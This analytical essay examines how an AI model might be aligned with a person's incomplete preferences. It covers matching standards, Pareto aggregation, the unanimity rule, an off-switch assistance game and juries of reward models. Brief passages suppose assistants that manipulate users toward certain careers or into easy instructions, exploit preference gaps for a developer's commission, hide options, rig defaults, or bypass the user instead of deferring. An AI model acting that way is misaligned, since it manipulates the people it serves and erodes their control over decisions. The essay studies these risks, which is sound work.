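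To detect a taste for randomising, Cettolin and Riedl asked people in a follow-up experiment to pay a small amount for the random device. Of those who used it more than once, about half never paid and about a third always did. Someone who actively wants to randomise should be willing to pay a little for it, so Cettolin and Riedl attribute incomplete preferences only to those who never paid. According to *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), neither mistakes nor distorted views of probability can account for the pattern.

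Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, separate the explanations with a test that allows for a wide range of complete preferences. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger. For each shape, a student compared a bet on it with lotteries for the same prize, covering every possible chance of winning. She could report a range of chances for which she wanted a coin toss to decide between the bet and the lottery.

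Suppose she reports a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both shapes, and consider a lottery with a 54 per cent chance of winning.

1. She has chosen a coin toss between a bet on the left shape and this lottery over the lottery itself. If her preferences are complete, she must regard the toss as at least as good.
2. The same is true of a coin toss between a bet on the right shape and the lottery.
3. Assume that if two options are each at least as good as a third, then so is a mixture of them. This assumption, called convexity, allows for people who like to hedge.
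4. In an even mixture of the two tosses, she gets the lottery half of the time. In the other half, she bets on a randomly chosen shape and wins with a 50 per cent chance, whichever shape is larger.
5. The mixture therefore wins with a 52 per cent chance. She would have to regard this as at least as good as a 54 per cent chance, which makes no sense.

So her preferences are either incomplete or not convex. Students could also divide their bet between the two shapes, and did in 63 per cent of all rounds. Of these rounds, 32 per cent fitted indifference, 38 per cent fitted some other complete preference that allows hedging, and 30 per cent fitted neither. Halevy and colleagues regard the 30 per cent as a lower bound for incompleteness, because a person's choices can fit a complete preference even if she doesn't have one.

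They also had students compare pairs of squares and pairs of rectangles, with the two shapes in each pair almost equal in area. The students picked the larger shape about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for squares and 55 per cent for rectangles. For squares, half of the answers put both chances at exactly 50 per cent, which indicates indifference. For rectangles, only 18 per cent did, and more than half included a range. Judging a rectangle requires two lengths, while a square requires only one. So people can be indifferent in one comparison and undecided in another that is equally difficult.

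This experiment concerns beliefs rather than tastes, since every student wants to bet on the larger shape and one shape is in fact larger. The students' answers still looked like incomplete preferences. Someone who has a complete preference but is unsure what it is could give the same kind of answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people do not average over their doubts than that they have no complete preference to be unsure about.

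Other mixing experiments support different explanations. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney let people set the odds of receiving each of two lotteries, or leave the odds open to signal uncertainty. They left the odds open in only 10 to 15 per cent of answers. When they set the odds, about half of the answers were genuine mixtures, and stochastic choice could explain 75 to 80 per cent of those.

### Results that do not fit the family model

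Some studies find that allowing incomplete preferences does not help explain people's choices. Bouacida let people choose several tasks from a menu and paid them a little extra for each additional task they chose. Complete and transitive preferences could explain 40 per cent of the choices, and allowing them to be incomplete explained no more. Complete preferences explained 96 per cent when choices could also depend on the menu. Bouacida concludes that indifference is widespread.

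Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, also finds a lot of indifference. He let 138 people choose one or more gift-card pairs from each of 50 menus, without a bonus for choosing more. He counted 100 of them as close to maximising a utility function, because their choices fitted a complete ranking once he removed at most 15 of their 50 choices. Of these 100, 83 per cent were indifferent between at least two options. But people could not decline to choose, and someone who could not rank two gift-card pairs might also have selected both, so some of what he counts as indifference may be missing preferences.

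Intransitive preferences are a bigger problem for the family model, because no family of utility functions can reproduce a preference cycle. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds that incompleteness and intransitivity appear together in data on choice under uncertainty. Most existing theories allow only one of the two. The family model allows incompleteness, and theories based on regret allow intransitivity.

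One way to defend the use of a set of utility functions is to apply it to a person's judgements rather than her choices. In this view, which Nielsen and Rigotti take from earlier theorists, judgements are transitive but may be incomplete. Choices are complete because people have to make them, so they may form cycles. In their study, 4.0 per cent of forced choices violated transitivity. When people could say that they were indifferent or did not know, 1.7 per cent of strict rankings did, or 3.3 per cent counting violations that involve indifference. Only 29 per cent of the violations in forced choice involved a comparison that the person had elsewhere marked as a tie or "don't know", so most of them need another explanation, such as mistakes or fluctuating tastes.

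## What it could mean for an AI to match a family

Even if Ana's family of utility functions describes her judgements correctly, her assistant could have a different family, a single utility function or none at all. Whether it is aligned with her depends on which features of her preferences it has to match, so it can pass one reasonable test of alignment and fail another.

### Three standards

Let U be Ana's family and V the assistant's. The assistant ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M when every function in V gives L at least as high an expected utility. If V has only one member, the assistant ranks every pair. Here are three standards it could meet:

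- *Same relation.* For all lotteries L and M, the assistant ranks L at least as high as M if and only if L ≽ M. It therefore leaves exactly the same pairs unranked as Ana does. This holds when U and V generate the same closed convex cone, even if the two families have no member in common.
- *Compatible completion.* The assistant has one utility function v. If L ≽ M, then v gives L at least as high an expected utility as M, and if L ≻ M, it gives L a higher one. So v is an Aumann utility for Ana.
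- *Permitted conduct.* From any set of options, the assistant picks one that Ana's preference permits, whatever makes it do so.

The last standard, permitted conduct, depends on which options an incomplete preference permits, and theorists disagree about that. On the lenient view that it permits every maximal option, an assistant that maximises a compatible completion always meets the standard, because its choices are maximal. But an assistant can also meet the standard without maximising any compatible completion, for example by picking the suburban flat C from Ana's five homes.

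An assistant with the same preference relation as Ana still needs a rule for choosing between unranked options, such as when A and B are the only options.

### Which utilities respect Ana's rankings

An assistant respects Ana's weak rankings if it ranks L at least as high as M whenever she does. It does so exactly when every function in V lies in the closed convex cone of U. The proof relies on the uniqueness of that cone, which Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) state as a lemma in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*.

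1. Suppose that every function in V lies in the cone. Functions from the cone never contradict a weak ranking, so if L ≽ M, every function in V rates L at least as high as M.
2. Now suppose that the assistant respects every weak ranking, and merge the two families. If L ≽ M, every function in U rates L at least as high as M, and so does every function in V. If L ⋡ M, some function in U rates L lower than M, and that function is still in the merged family. So the merged family represents Ana's preference, just as U does.
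3. By uniqueness, the merged family and U generate the same cone. Every function in V therefore lies in the cone of U.

Ana's cone contains every function of the form α·(career-heavy) + β·(family-heavy) + a constant, where α and β are not negative. The next table applies this to six possible assistants.

| Assistant's utility functions | Keeps her weak rankings | Keeps her strict preferences | Leaves the same pairs unranked |
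|---|---|---|---|
| Both of Ana's columns | yes | yes | yes |
| Two weighted averages, w = 0.7 and w = 0.3 | yes | yes | no |
| One weighted average, w = 0.7 | yes | yes | no |
| Career-heavy column only | yes | no | no |
| A constant | yes | no | no |
| Career-heavy minus family-heavy | no | no | no |

The assistant that gives career a weight of 0.7 and family a weight of 0.3 rates A at 7 and B at 3. It never contradicts Ana, but it ranks A above B and she does not. It also rates C at 4, above B, and rates the worse suburban flat D the same as B.

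Like Ana, the assistant with two weighted averages leaves A and B unranked, because one function rates them 7 and 3 and the other rates them 3 and 7. Ana also leaves A and D unranked, but the assistant ranks A above D because the first function rates them 7 and 3 and the second rates both 3.

The difference between the columns gives C and D the same utility, although Ana strictly prefers one to the other. It also gives C a higher utility than the 40–60 lottery between A and B, which violates her weak preference for the lottery over C and puts the difference outside her cone.

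Requiring an assistant to keep Ana's weak rankings is very easy to meet, since an assistant with a constant utility function does so by being indifferent between everything. Requiring it to keep her strict preferences as well rules this out. But if a test includes only pairs that Ana ranks, an assistant that puts a weight of 0.01, 0.7 or 0.99 on career would still pass. To find out whether the assistant has filled the gaps in her preferences, a tester has to include pairs that she leaves unranked.

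### Copying the gaps

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people may want AI systems to represent the gaps in their preferences faithfully. A system without those gaps might reliably promote some outcomes over others before people have formed a preference between them. For example, it might manipulate people into particular careers because it was programmed to treat those careers as best.

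Wang makes a similar argument with a case that involves no uncertainty or disagreement. In this case, all ethics experts agree on which values matter and that several ways of weighing them are permissible. They are all certain that a particular choice is hard. An AI with one fixed set of weights cannot identify the choice as hard, so it is misaligned with the experts.

Wang adds that people would distrust such an AI. If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between the Free French and his mother, we would think something was wrong with him. This argument is weaker, because people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without asking it to recognise hard ones. Wang concedes this, but thinks the problem matters more for AI agents, which are more general and work with less supervision.

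Wang suggests giving an assistant several reward models, each with its own weights on the objectives, so that it reproduces the gaps in human preferences. Together, the reward models form a family of utility functions. When they rank different options best, the assistant treats the choice as hard. Wang has not tested this design and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

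Speed matters for some tasks. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. The same-relation standard is also all or nothing. An assistant that includes Ana's weights from 0.01 to 0.99 but not the extremes fails it because of trades she may never face. A useful version would have to specify which gaps matter.

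Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a safety benefit in incomplete preferences. An assistant that gets a reward for each instruction it carries out, and maximises the total over time, has an incentive to persuade its user to give instructions that are easy to satisfy. As a remedy, they propose an assistant that ranks two possible futures against each other if they contain the same sequence of instructions, and leaves them unranked otherwise. They say it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

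This argument supports giving the AI gaps in its preferences, but not the same gaps as Ana's. She may well have preferences between futures in which she gives different instructions. An assistant built this way would leave those futures unranked, so it would fail the same-relation standard.

### Filling the gaps with one utility

A compatible completion is much closer to how engineers build AI systems today. According to Wang, a self-driving car's planning software typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one weighted cost, and engineers set the weights using test scenarios. Nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. Wang similarly argues that when a language model is trained on a written list of principles, training settles the trade-offs between them by producing a single reward model.

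Such systems are not guaranteed to keep all of a person's rankings. One that did would have the advantage of always having an answer and never choosing an option when Ana strictly preferred another available one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, because people doing these tasks are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. Their preferences in those settings therefore have few gaps to fill.

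In Ana's choice of home, by contrast, assistants with w = 0.7 and w = 0.3 both have compatible completions, but the first would pay to move her from the village house to the city flat, and the second would pay to move her back. Ana can object that whoever set the weight decided where she lives, but not that either move made her worse off, since neither gives her something she disprefers.

### Judging only what the assistant does

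An outsider can check whether an assistant's conduct is permitted without knowing how the assistant works. This helps with language models, because it is unclear whether they have preferences at all. Wang doubts that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is weighing real options, since it is playing the role of a decision-maker by predicting text. A standard that covers only conduct can be applied without settling that question.

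The weakness is that an assistant can use gaps in Ana's preferences for someone else's benefit. Suppose its developer earns a commission on city flats, and the assistant picks A whenever the choice is between A and B. Each choice is permitted, and no single one reveals the bias. A tester would have to notice the pattern across many choices and then distinguish it from a harmless habit.

The assistant may also control which options are on the list. If it leaves off the cheaper flat A+ and then picks A, its choice is maximal among the remaining homes. So the standard needs to cover how the assistant draws up the list as well as what it picks. An assistant that meets the compatible-completion standard has no reason to hide A+, because its utility function rates A+ above A.

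### Several people with families of their own

Many assistants act for more than one person, and the classic result about this is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the people and the assistant all have complete preferences that satisfy the expected utility axioms. The Pareto principle requires the assistant to rank L at least as high as M whenever every person does. Harsanyi proved that the assistant satisfies this principle if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the people's utility functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant.

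Danan and colleagues extend this to people with incomplete preferences. Each person has a family, which here includes all weighted averages of its members, and the assistant has a family too. The Pareto principle then holds if and only if every function v in the assistant's family has the form

v = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + a constant,

where u₁ comes from the first person's family, u₂ from the second person's and so on, and no θ is negative. Different functions in the assistant's family can use different weights and different members. The theorem needs a technical condition, which is satisfied if finitely many functions generate each person's family. Without it, some of the assistant's functions may only be limits of such sums. With one person, the theorem says that the assistant's functions lie in that person's cone, which is the containment result above.

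The assistant's preferences can be more complete than everyone else's, since it may pick one utility function from each family and add them up. They can also be less complete. If one member of a couple has complete preferences given by Ana's career-heavy column and the other has complete preferences given by the family-heavy column, their assistant may use both columns as its family. It then has exactly Ana's preferences, including their gaps, although neither member of the couple has any.

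Danan and colleagues also study a weaker principle, which only requires the assistant to be indifferent when everyone is. The assistant may then add one of a person's utility functions and subtract another of the same person's, so it can go against what everybody prefers. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove related theorems in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*. These theorems assume neither continuity nor completeness, so they cover people like Ben, whose preferences no family of utility functions reproduces exactly.

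The Pareto principle rules out little when some people have no preference. Suppose Ana will share a home with Felix, who also weighs career against family but accepts only weights on career from 0.6 to 0.8. Felix prefers the city flat A to the village house B, and Ana does not rank them. Their assistant could average Ana's family-heavy column with Felix's 0.6 weighting, which gives a weight of 0.3 on career. It would then rate B at 7 and A at 3 and choose the village house. The Pareto principle allows this, although Felix prefers the flat and Ana does not prefer the house.

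*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) proposes a second principle, Pareto*, to rule out such cases. If no person regards L as at least as good as M, the assistant must not rank L at least as high as M. Neither Ana nor Felix regards B as at least as good as A, so the assistant must not rank B at least as high as A.

Their theorem assumes that at least one pair of outcomes is ranked the same way by every function in every family, as A+ and A are for Ana and Felix. Pareto* then holds if and only if, for every way of choosing one function from each person's family, the assistant's family contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The Pareto principle limits which functions the assistant may add to its family, and Pareto* prevents it from leaving out any combination.

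Suppose that the assistant's family contains a weighted sum of every combination. If nobody regards L as at least as good as M, each person has a function that rates M higher than L. The assistant's family contains a weighted sum of these functions, which also rates M higher, so the assistant does not rank L at least as high as M. Conversely, suppose that some combination has no weighted sum in the assistant's family. A separating surface then yields two lotteries, L and M, such that every function in that combination rates M higher than L, but every function in the assistant's family rates L at least as high as M. The assistant therefore ranks L at least as high as M when nobody else does, which violates Pareto*.

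Together, the two principles require the assistant's family to contain every weight from 0.6 to 0.8, because Ana and Felix both accept these weights and adding a utility function to itself only rescales it. The family may also contain any of Ana's other weights. The assistant will therefore either prefer the city flat or leave the two homes unranked.

If everyone has the same family, the two principles together require the assistant to have that family too, apart from the choice of zero and unit for each function. The Pareto principle alone would let the assistant use just one function from the family. When there is only one person, the Pareto principle requires the assistant to keep all of that person's weak rankings and the other principle requires it to add none, so together they are equivalent to the same-relation standard.

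They do not guarantee that everyone's preferences count, because some weights can be zero. For example, an assistant that copies Felix and ignores Ana satisfies both.

Pareto* also becomes much harder to satisfy when people are unsure about facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example with two politicians who both think the probability of some event is between 20 and 80 per cent. A reform would give the first politician 30 points if the event happens and −70 if it does not, and the second the reverse. Without the reform, both get 0.

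The reform is worth 10 points to the first politician at a probability of 80 per cent, and 10 points to the second at 20 per cent. So neither regards the status quo as at least as good as the reform, and by Pareto* society must not either. But whatever happens, the reform loses the two politicians 40 points in total. They agree only because each relies on a probability that suits them.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's tastes differ enough, Pareto* usually makes one person a dictator over tastes. The only other possibility is that society gives weight only to people who share the same single probability estimate. They suggest applying Pareto* only to choices where people's tastes do not conflict.

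### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target, even if an assistant represents them perfectly. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and the results depend on context, other people and time. When preferences change because someone has learned more, an assistant could allow for this by asking what the person would want if better informed. But some changes have other causes. If Ana takes up a new way of life and weighs her career differently afterwards, neither her old family of utility functions nor her new one is better informed, so the assistant can't determine from her preferences alone which to match.

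They also object to adding up people's preferences. Harsanyi's argument assumes that a utility function represents each person, and applying it assumes that one person's gains can be compared with another's. Danan and colleagues' theorem does not require complete preferences, but it does not determine the weights on different people's preferences, so the objection about comparing gains remains. Adding up preferences can also cause problems in practice. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders may deserve a veto.

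Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with standards that fit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They argue that common training methods already do something like this. When raters compare a language model's answers, they usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless the answers are rather than what they themselves want, so their preferences are evidence about a standard.

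For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that does not assume it knows for certain what someone wants, respects other people's interests, and helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is better. If Ana were choosing between A and B, it would give her the information she needs and leave the decision to her.

Wang replies that norms for a role can leave options unranked, just as preferences can. If so, aligning an AI to norms instead of preferences does not remove the problem. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) gives examples of how such norms conflict. An accurate answer may cause harm, so honesty can conflict with harmlessness, and a cautious refusal may be harmless but unhelpful. The paper adds that some trade-offs are much worse than others, which suggests that a range of weights is acceptable, but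 not every weighting.

These examples are not enough to prove Wang's point, because Wang's own argument about objectives also applies to norms. Two norms may conflict in a case that still has a clear resolution. Refusing to say where a bomb is hidden harms people, and no reasonable weighting of the norms would favour it. The reply needs cases in which reasonable weightings disagree. Such cases probably exist, since an assistant's norms include competing aims, such as protecting people and respecting their choices, and nobody knows exactly how to weigh these against each other.

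Wang also expects preference data to remain important because there is so much of it, and because the alternatives rely more on experts and are therefore less democratic. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) goes further in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' direction by proposing "thick" models of value, whose structure lets an AI distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and apply those values to new situations.

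Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal specifies what an assistant should do when Ana has no preference, which her family of utility functions leaves open. But the proposal still needs something like that family, because an assistant that leaves hard choices to Ana and handles easy ones itself has to know that she ranks C above D and does not rank A against B.

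## Acting only when every utility agrees

An assistant that handles Ana's easy choices and leaves her the hard ones needs a rule for telling them apart. The most cautious candidate is the unanimity rule, under which the assistant switches from the current or default option only to one that every utility function in her set rates higher.

The unanimity rule goes back to the economist Truman Bewley, whose *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) dropped the completeness axiom and added an inertia assumption, under which a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative she prefers to it. His subject was uncertainty about facts. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that Bewley's decision-maker has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and prefers X to Y only if X has the higher expected utility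 under every distribution. The unanimity rule applies the same test to a set of utility functions. Its name comes from groups of advisers, for whom, as *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) puts it, "experts should all agree".

Inertia is partly caution, since someone who cannot tell whether a change would be an improvement has little reason to make it. It also stops Ana from swapping A+ for B and then B for A, which would leave her worse off than she started.

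The next table applies the rule to her five homes.

| Ana starts in | Homes that both columns rate higher | She ends up in |
|---|---|---|
| D: worse suburban flat (3, 3) | C | C |
| C: suburban flat (4, 4) | none | C |
| A: city flat (10, 0) | A+ | A+ |
| A+: cheaper city flat (11, 1) | none | A+ |
| B: village house (0, 10) | none | B |

From D, the assistant moves Ana to C and stops. From A, it takes the price cut but never moves her to B or C, because either move would lower her career score.

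The rule gives less guidance when the starting point is bad. Suppose Ana lives in the damp basement, which scores (0, 0). A+, C and D all beat it in both columns, and the rule doesn't determine which one to pick. If the assistant reads the advert for A+ first, she ends up in the city, and if it reads C or D first, she ends up in the suburbs. The Reserve Bank paper notes this gap in Bewley's theory and suggests ways to fill it, ranging from a rule that considers how today's move affects later ones to picking some midpoint.

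Requiring every utility to rate the new option higher can block a move that Ana prefers. She prefers the village house to the basement, but the two tie on career, so the career-heavy column does not rate the house higher and the rule blocks the move. The weighted averages with w strictly between 0 and 1 represent the same preference, and all of them rate the house higher. An assistant should therefore use a family like this, or move whenever Ana strictly prefers the new option.

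### What counts as doing nothing

Two people with Ana's preferences can end up in different homes and both refuse to swap. Behavioural economists usually explain such attachment by assuming that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this assumption makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves someone better or worse off. He shows that fixed but incomplete preferences can explain the same behaviour. So an assistant that sees Ana stay in the village should not conclude that she prefers it to the city.

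We can measure how strongly the rule favours the starting point by how much an offer must improve before Ana accepts it. Suppose again that each price cut adds one point to both of a home's scores. If Ana lives in B, she needs ten cuts on A before she moves, and if she lives in A, she needs ten cuts on B. Someone with complete preferences and w = 0.8 rates A at 8 and B at 2, so she needs six cuts on B to leave A, but would leave B for A even if A's price rose by the equivalent of almost six cuts. Chambers and colleagues turn this contrast into a general test, in which preferences are complete only if the two amounts always cancel out.

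The starting point can be unclear. Suppose Ana rents A+ and her lease ends in June. If the contract renews automatically, doing nothing keeps her there. If it lapses, doing nothing leaves her in the basement, and the rule allows several moves from there. The landlord's renewal clause therefore affects where she lives, although her preferences are the same either way.

The assistant could also set the default itself. If it favoured the village, it could sign a provisional contract for B and then apply the rule faithfully, which would keep B because no other home is better under every utility function. To prevent this, the default could be whatever would have happened without the assistant. That is often hard to determine, because Ana might have hired an estate agent instead.

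In some situations no option is neutral. A central bank that leaves its interest rate unchanged is still choosing a rate. A car approaching an obstacle will crash if it takes the default option of carrying on. Braking and swerving may both be better than carrying on under every way of weighing safety against comfort, but the unanimity rule does not determine which of the two to choose.

### Paralysis

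Adding a utility function to a family can remove moves that the rule allows but cannot add any. In the next table, Ana starts in C and the range of weights w on career widens. A+ scores 1 + 10w, A scores 10w, B scores 10 − 10w and C scores 4.

| Weights on career in the family | Moves from C that every member favours |
|---|---|
| 0.5 only | A+, A, B |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | A+, A |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | A+ |
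| 0 to 1 | none |

The Reserve Bank paper finds the same effect for probabilities. A decision-maker who considers a wider range of probabilities can compare fewer gambles with the status quo and is less likely to give it up.

How restrictive the rule is depends on how much the functions in the set differ, since adding a weighted average of two existing members changes nothing. Functions that represent very different concerns can make the rule almost useless. If each of ten functions had an even chance of favouring an offer, independently of the others, all ten would favour about one offer in a thousand. Lotteries can get around this problem. Even if the family includes every weight from 0 to 1, every function gives a coin toss between A+ and B a higher expected utility than C. But Ana may reasonably refuse the toss if she accepts Negative Dominance.

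### Staying put, abstaining or asking

If the utility functions disagree, the assistant can keep the default, tell Ana that it has no recommendation, or ask her a question. Keeping the default makes the choice without her, which is bad if she would have wanted to think about it.

Asking helps if the assistant does not know her preferences well. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests language models on this with a group of four residents who must share one of four flats. In one example, the residents rank the flats as follows:

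| Resident | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | flat 4, flat 3, flat 1, flat 2 |
| 2 | flat 4, flat 2, flat 1, flat 3 |
| 3 | flat 1, flat 3, flat 2, flat 4 |
| 4 | flat 2, flat 4, flat 1, flat 3 |

Suppose the aim is to spare every resident their last choice. Flat 1 is the only flat that nobody ranks last. If the model cannot see how resident 1 ranks flats 1 and 3, it should still pick flat 1, because that resident ranks it second or third either way. If it cannot see how resident 1 ranks flats 1 and 2, it should ask, because flat 1 might be that resident's last choice, which would make flat 2 the better pick.

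The group's aim can also be unclear. Flat 4 wins whether the group adds up the rankings or counts first places, so if these are the only possible aims, the model should pick flat 4. If the aim might also be to spare the worst-off resident, the model should ask which aim the group has. This is the unanimity rule with a question added for when the possible aims favor different flats.

In this benchmark, every hidden ranking exists and a resident can report it. Once the assistant knows that Ana does not rank A and B, asking again which she prefers will get the same answer. The assistant could instead ask whether she wants to decide herself, wait, or let it pick. People also put off decisions for more than one reason. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people deferred more when the options conflicted, and others in which they deferred more when the options were about equally attractive.

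People do not fully agree on when an AI should ask. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators judged whether an AI agent should act, ask, request something or refuse in each of 156 scenarios. All three agreed in only 79 scenarios, and at least two agreed in 149. The majority label was to ask in 71 of those 149 scenarios and to act in 69. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the majority label 73.4 per cent of the time. When two annotators agreed, the third matched them 74 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the annotator.

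### A game in which the assistant can defer

In an assistance game, an AI tries to maximise a person's utility, but only the person knows what that utility is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used such a game in 2017 to study when an AI would let a person switch it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend it to a person with several utility functions. With Ana as the person, it goes like this:

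1. Ana sends the assistant a record of her past choices, which it uses to form probabilities for what her utility functions might be.
2. There is a current option o and a new option x. The assistant can carry out x at once, keep o, or defer to Ana.
3. If it defers, Ana either allows x or switches the assistant off and keeps o.

The payoff is a list of numbers, one for each of Ana's utility functions. Acting at once gives her utilities for x, and doing nothing gives her utilities for o. Deferring gives her utilities for x if she judges x better than o, and her utilities for o otherwise. Under deferral, Ana therefore applies the unanimity rule herself, because she keeps the old option whenever she does not rank the two. She may make mistakes, which the model represents by adding random noise to each of her utilities when she compares the options.

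One action dominates another if its expected payoff is at least as high on every utility and higher on at least one. Benavoli and colleagues' fifth proposition covers four cases:

| Does Ana make mistakes? | Is the assistant certain of her utilities? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | Nothing dominates deferring. |
| yes | yes | Another action always dominates deferring. |
| no | no | Nothing dominates deferring. |
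| yes | no | It depends on the numbers. |

In the first case, Ana chooses as a fully informed assistant would, so deferring loses nothing. In the second, suppose that Ana lives in D and the assistant proposes C. If she wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 3.9 in each column, while acting at once is worth 4.

The third case relies on a fact about averages. With a single utility function, if Ana makes no mistakes, she always picks the better of the two options. Her average utility is then at least as high as the average from always taking either one, so deferring to her is at least as good as any other action. Benavoli and colleagues apply this argument to each utility function separately. In the fourth case, the assistant has to weigh what Ana knows against how often she errs.

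Benavoli and colleagues say that these results hold when one option is strictly better than the other, and that otherwise the assistant remains undecided. This is a large restriction, because the unranked cases are the reason for using several utilities. The second and third results can both fail in those cases.

For the second, suppose that Ana lives in A, the assistant proposes B, and she accepts by mistake 10 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth (9, 1). Neither A, worth (10, 0), nor B, worth (0, 10), is at least as good under both utilities, so neither dominates deferring.

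For the third, suppose that Ana lives in C and never makes mistakes. The assistant thinks that a new home is equally likely to add six points to her career score and take four from her family score, or the reverse. If it defers, she keeps C in both cases. If it moves her without asking, she gains an average of one point on each score, so moving her dominates deferring.

The example is not unusual. Suppose the gains on the two utilities are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Deferring is then worth about 0.91 on each utility, while acting at once is worth 1.

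The argument about averages fails here because Ana has to take one whole option and cannot take the larger number on each utility separately, and she turns down every unranked option. An assistant that maximises these averages can have a reason to bypass her because it expects her to follow the unanimity rule. Someone who accepts Negative Dominance can reply that the average gain is no reason to move her, since she would not prefer either possible home to C.

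They argue for allowing incomplete preferences without relying on these examples. In their argument, someone who has to pick between unranked options will sometimes reverse her choice, which makes her look error-prone to the assistant and gives it less reason to defer to her.

They also add a penalty for every message to the version with a single utility function. An assistant that is certain of Ana's utility then never defers, even if she makes no mistakes. If she makes no mistakes, an uncertain assistant defers only when the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty. In 1,000 simulations without the penalty, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of a person's utility never deferred.

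### A jury of reward models

Wang's several reward models, one for each acceptable weighting of the objectives, would build the unanimity rule into the assistant. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury. Most systems that combine models average them or take a vote to reach a better-informed judgment. Wang's assistant would have a preference only if every model favoured the same option, and would be indifferent only if every model rated the options equal. A small improvement to one option would usually not make every model favour it, so the assistant would answer the small-improvement test as Ana does.

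Wang hopes this would ease three problems with aligning an AI that never finds a choice hard. Often no single set of weights is correct (blockage), people may distrust such an AI (untrustworthiness), and data about people's choices may not reveal their preferences (unreliability). For example, if someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, the data do not show whether she preferred Lisbon, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference while deliberating.

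The proposal addresses blockage directly. It may ease untrustworthiness, if the assistant tells people when its models disagree. It does much less for unreliability, because someone still has to decide which weightings to include. Wang doubts that developers could learn this from the public, since few people reliably distinguish options they cannot rank from options they find equal or know too little about. If the range of weightings is too narrow, the models will agree on choices that people find hard, and if it is too wide, the assistant will hardly ever act.

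Wang thinks handing hard choices back to humans would probably defeat the purpose of algorithmic trading and of some medical and military systems, just as it would with self-driving cars.

The assistant could instead pick at random, which seems fine for Lisbon and Barcelona but not for the choice Sartre's student faced. Or it could resolve the choice by reconsidering its aims, as people sometimes do. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI do this as people can, and warns that an AI able to change its own objectives might drift away from ours. A car can still use the unanimity rule to eliminate manoeuvres that are worse on every weighting, but it needs some other way to choose among the rest.

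### Do reward models agree?

Several recent experiments measure agreement among AI models, mostly to catch errors. *CUARewardBench* (2025) evaluates models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Its strict unanimity method accepts a verdict only if all the judges agree and abstains otherwise. Giving the judges differently worded prompts made their negative verdicts even more reliable.

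*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows the downside of requiring unanimity. A panel of four models answered mathematics problems, and the table compares answering every problem with answering only when all four agreed.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on all problems | Share with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
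| AIME-2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |

Unanimous answers were more accurate on every benchmark, but much rarer on the hard ones. On two benchmarks of science and general knowledge, unanimous answers were right only 77 and 70 per cent of the time, because the models shared some errors. A jury of reward models could likewise agree on a mistake about Ana.

Models that disagree about the answer to a mathematics problem can't all be right, but two reward models that disagree about A and B could both be reasonable. Their disagreement can also come from training alone. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, and they still disagreed when judging the same answers to the same prompts. A jury built from such models would mark some choices as hard even though everyone finds them easy.

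*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closer to what Wang needs, because its reward models are meant to differ. It trains up to eight models so that the share of models favouring an answer matches the share of people who favour it. Two to four models were enough to match people's votes better than any single model that always picks one side, and the models ranked answers in clearly different ways. But the shares describe a population, and Ana's family has no meaningful shares.

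A single reward model has to score every answer with one formula, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes proofs that this constraint can prevent it from giving the higher score to an answer that every annotator prefers. This is a reason to check for unanimity explicitly instead of expecting training to preserve it.

Developers also have to decide what to do with disagreement during training. According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), some methods lower the reward where the models disagree, and others use the disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a filter that drops cases on which a panel of judges disagrees. A model trained this way gets no guidance from the panel on those cases, but it will still answer when a user raises one. To abstain, it would also have to learn to recognise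 such cases and leave the decision to the user.

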